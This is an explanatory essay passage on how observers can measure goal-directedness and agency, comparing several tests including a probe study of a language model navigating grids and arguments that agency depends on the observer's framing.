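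The test can also separate ends from means, which observing behaviour in a single environment often can't do. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position was only a means. Similarly, an observer could find out whether Miriam values vaccination for its own sake by checking whether she would still want a flu vaccine that had stopped working.

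However, the proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that those agents know about each change and always respond in the best way. The woman who prefers curry but never checks the far counter would not respond when curry became more likely there, so the method could miss her interest in it. Somebody also has to say which variables matter, and which of them describe the mechanisms that govern the others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the same mouse counts as an agent if a diagram shows the mechanisms separately, but not if it leaves them out.

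MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does:

$$\max_{\beta}\; E\left[\ln P_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $P_\beta(a)$ is the probability of action *a* under the exponential choice formula, *n* is the number of actions available, and the average is over the actions the agent actually takes. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

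A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. The measure treats a maximizer and a minimizer alike, though MacDermott and colleagues note that the observer could add a minus sign when behaviour does worse than chance. The measure also can't distinguish procedures A and B, since they lead to the same lunches.

The score depends heavily on what the observer measures. Suppose the woman goes to whichever counter her friend is serving at and takes whatever is there. An observer who recorded only the dishes would see nearly random choices and score her near zero, while one who recorded where her friend was would give her the maximum. If the "goal" can be the choice itself, anyone whose choices are perfectly regular also gets the maximum, including the colleague who has curry out of habit.

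*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because it treats behaviour as the mark of agency, and recommends looking at mechanisms. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine both behaviour and mechanisms in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to navigate grids to a goal square, and trained probes to recover its map of the grid from its internal activity. The map was coarse but roughly preserved the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be right on the model's map, which would suggest that the model has limited knowledge rather than a different goal.

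In one version the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which they could do because they had chosen the goal. Someone who came across the model without being told its goal might have listed keys among its goals.

| Test | Sign of a goal | What the observer supplies |
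|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal explains behaviour better than fixed reactions do | The system's boundary, inputs and outputs, the candidate goals, and their prior probabilities |
| Kenton and colleagues | Behaviour changes when its consequences change | The variables, and which of them describe mechanisms |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal predicts behaviour better than chance does | Which variables are decisions, and which the goal could be about |
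| Arghal and colleagues | Behaviour and internal activity both fit the goal | The grid, the goal and the best route |

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no test could avoid such choices. An observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without a rule for which goals are meaningful, a rock could count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Some are plainly better than others for a given purpose, and they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might help to choose among them.

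In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either behaviour or internal states. In one experiment they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A second program did no better than chance at identifying each network's task from its connection strengths. This is weak evidence that the goals were undetectable, because a better program might have found them. Kenton and colleagues' method would also look at how a network responds to changes, which its connection strengths alone don't make obvious.

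Their more persuasive argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or even just something yellow. The woman's trips to the curry counter could likewise be for curry, a filling meal or a chat with her friend. An observer could tell these apart by moving the friend to another counter or offering a filling stew, but there would always be more distinctions to test. She could shorten the list by saying which distinctions matter to her.
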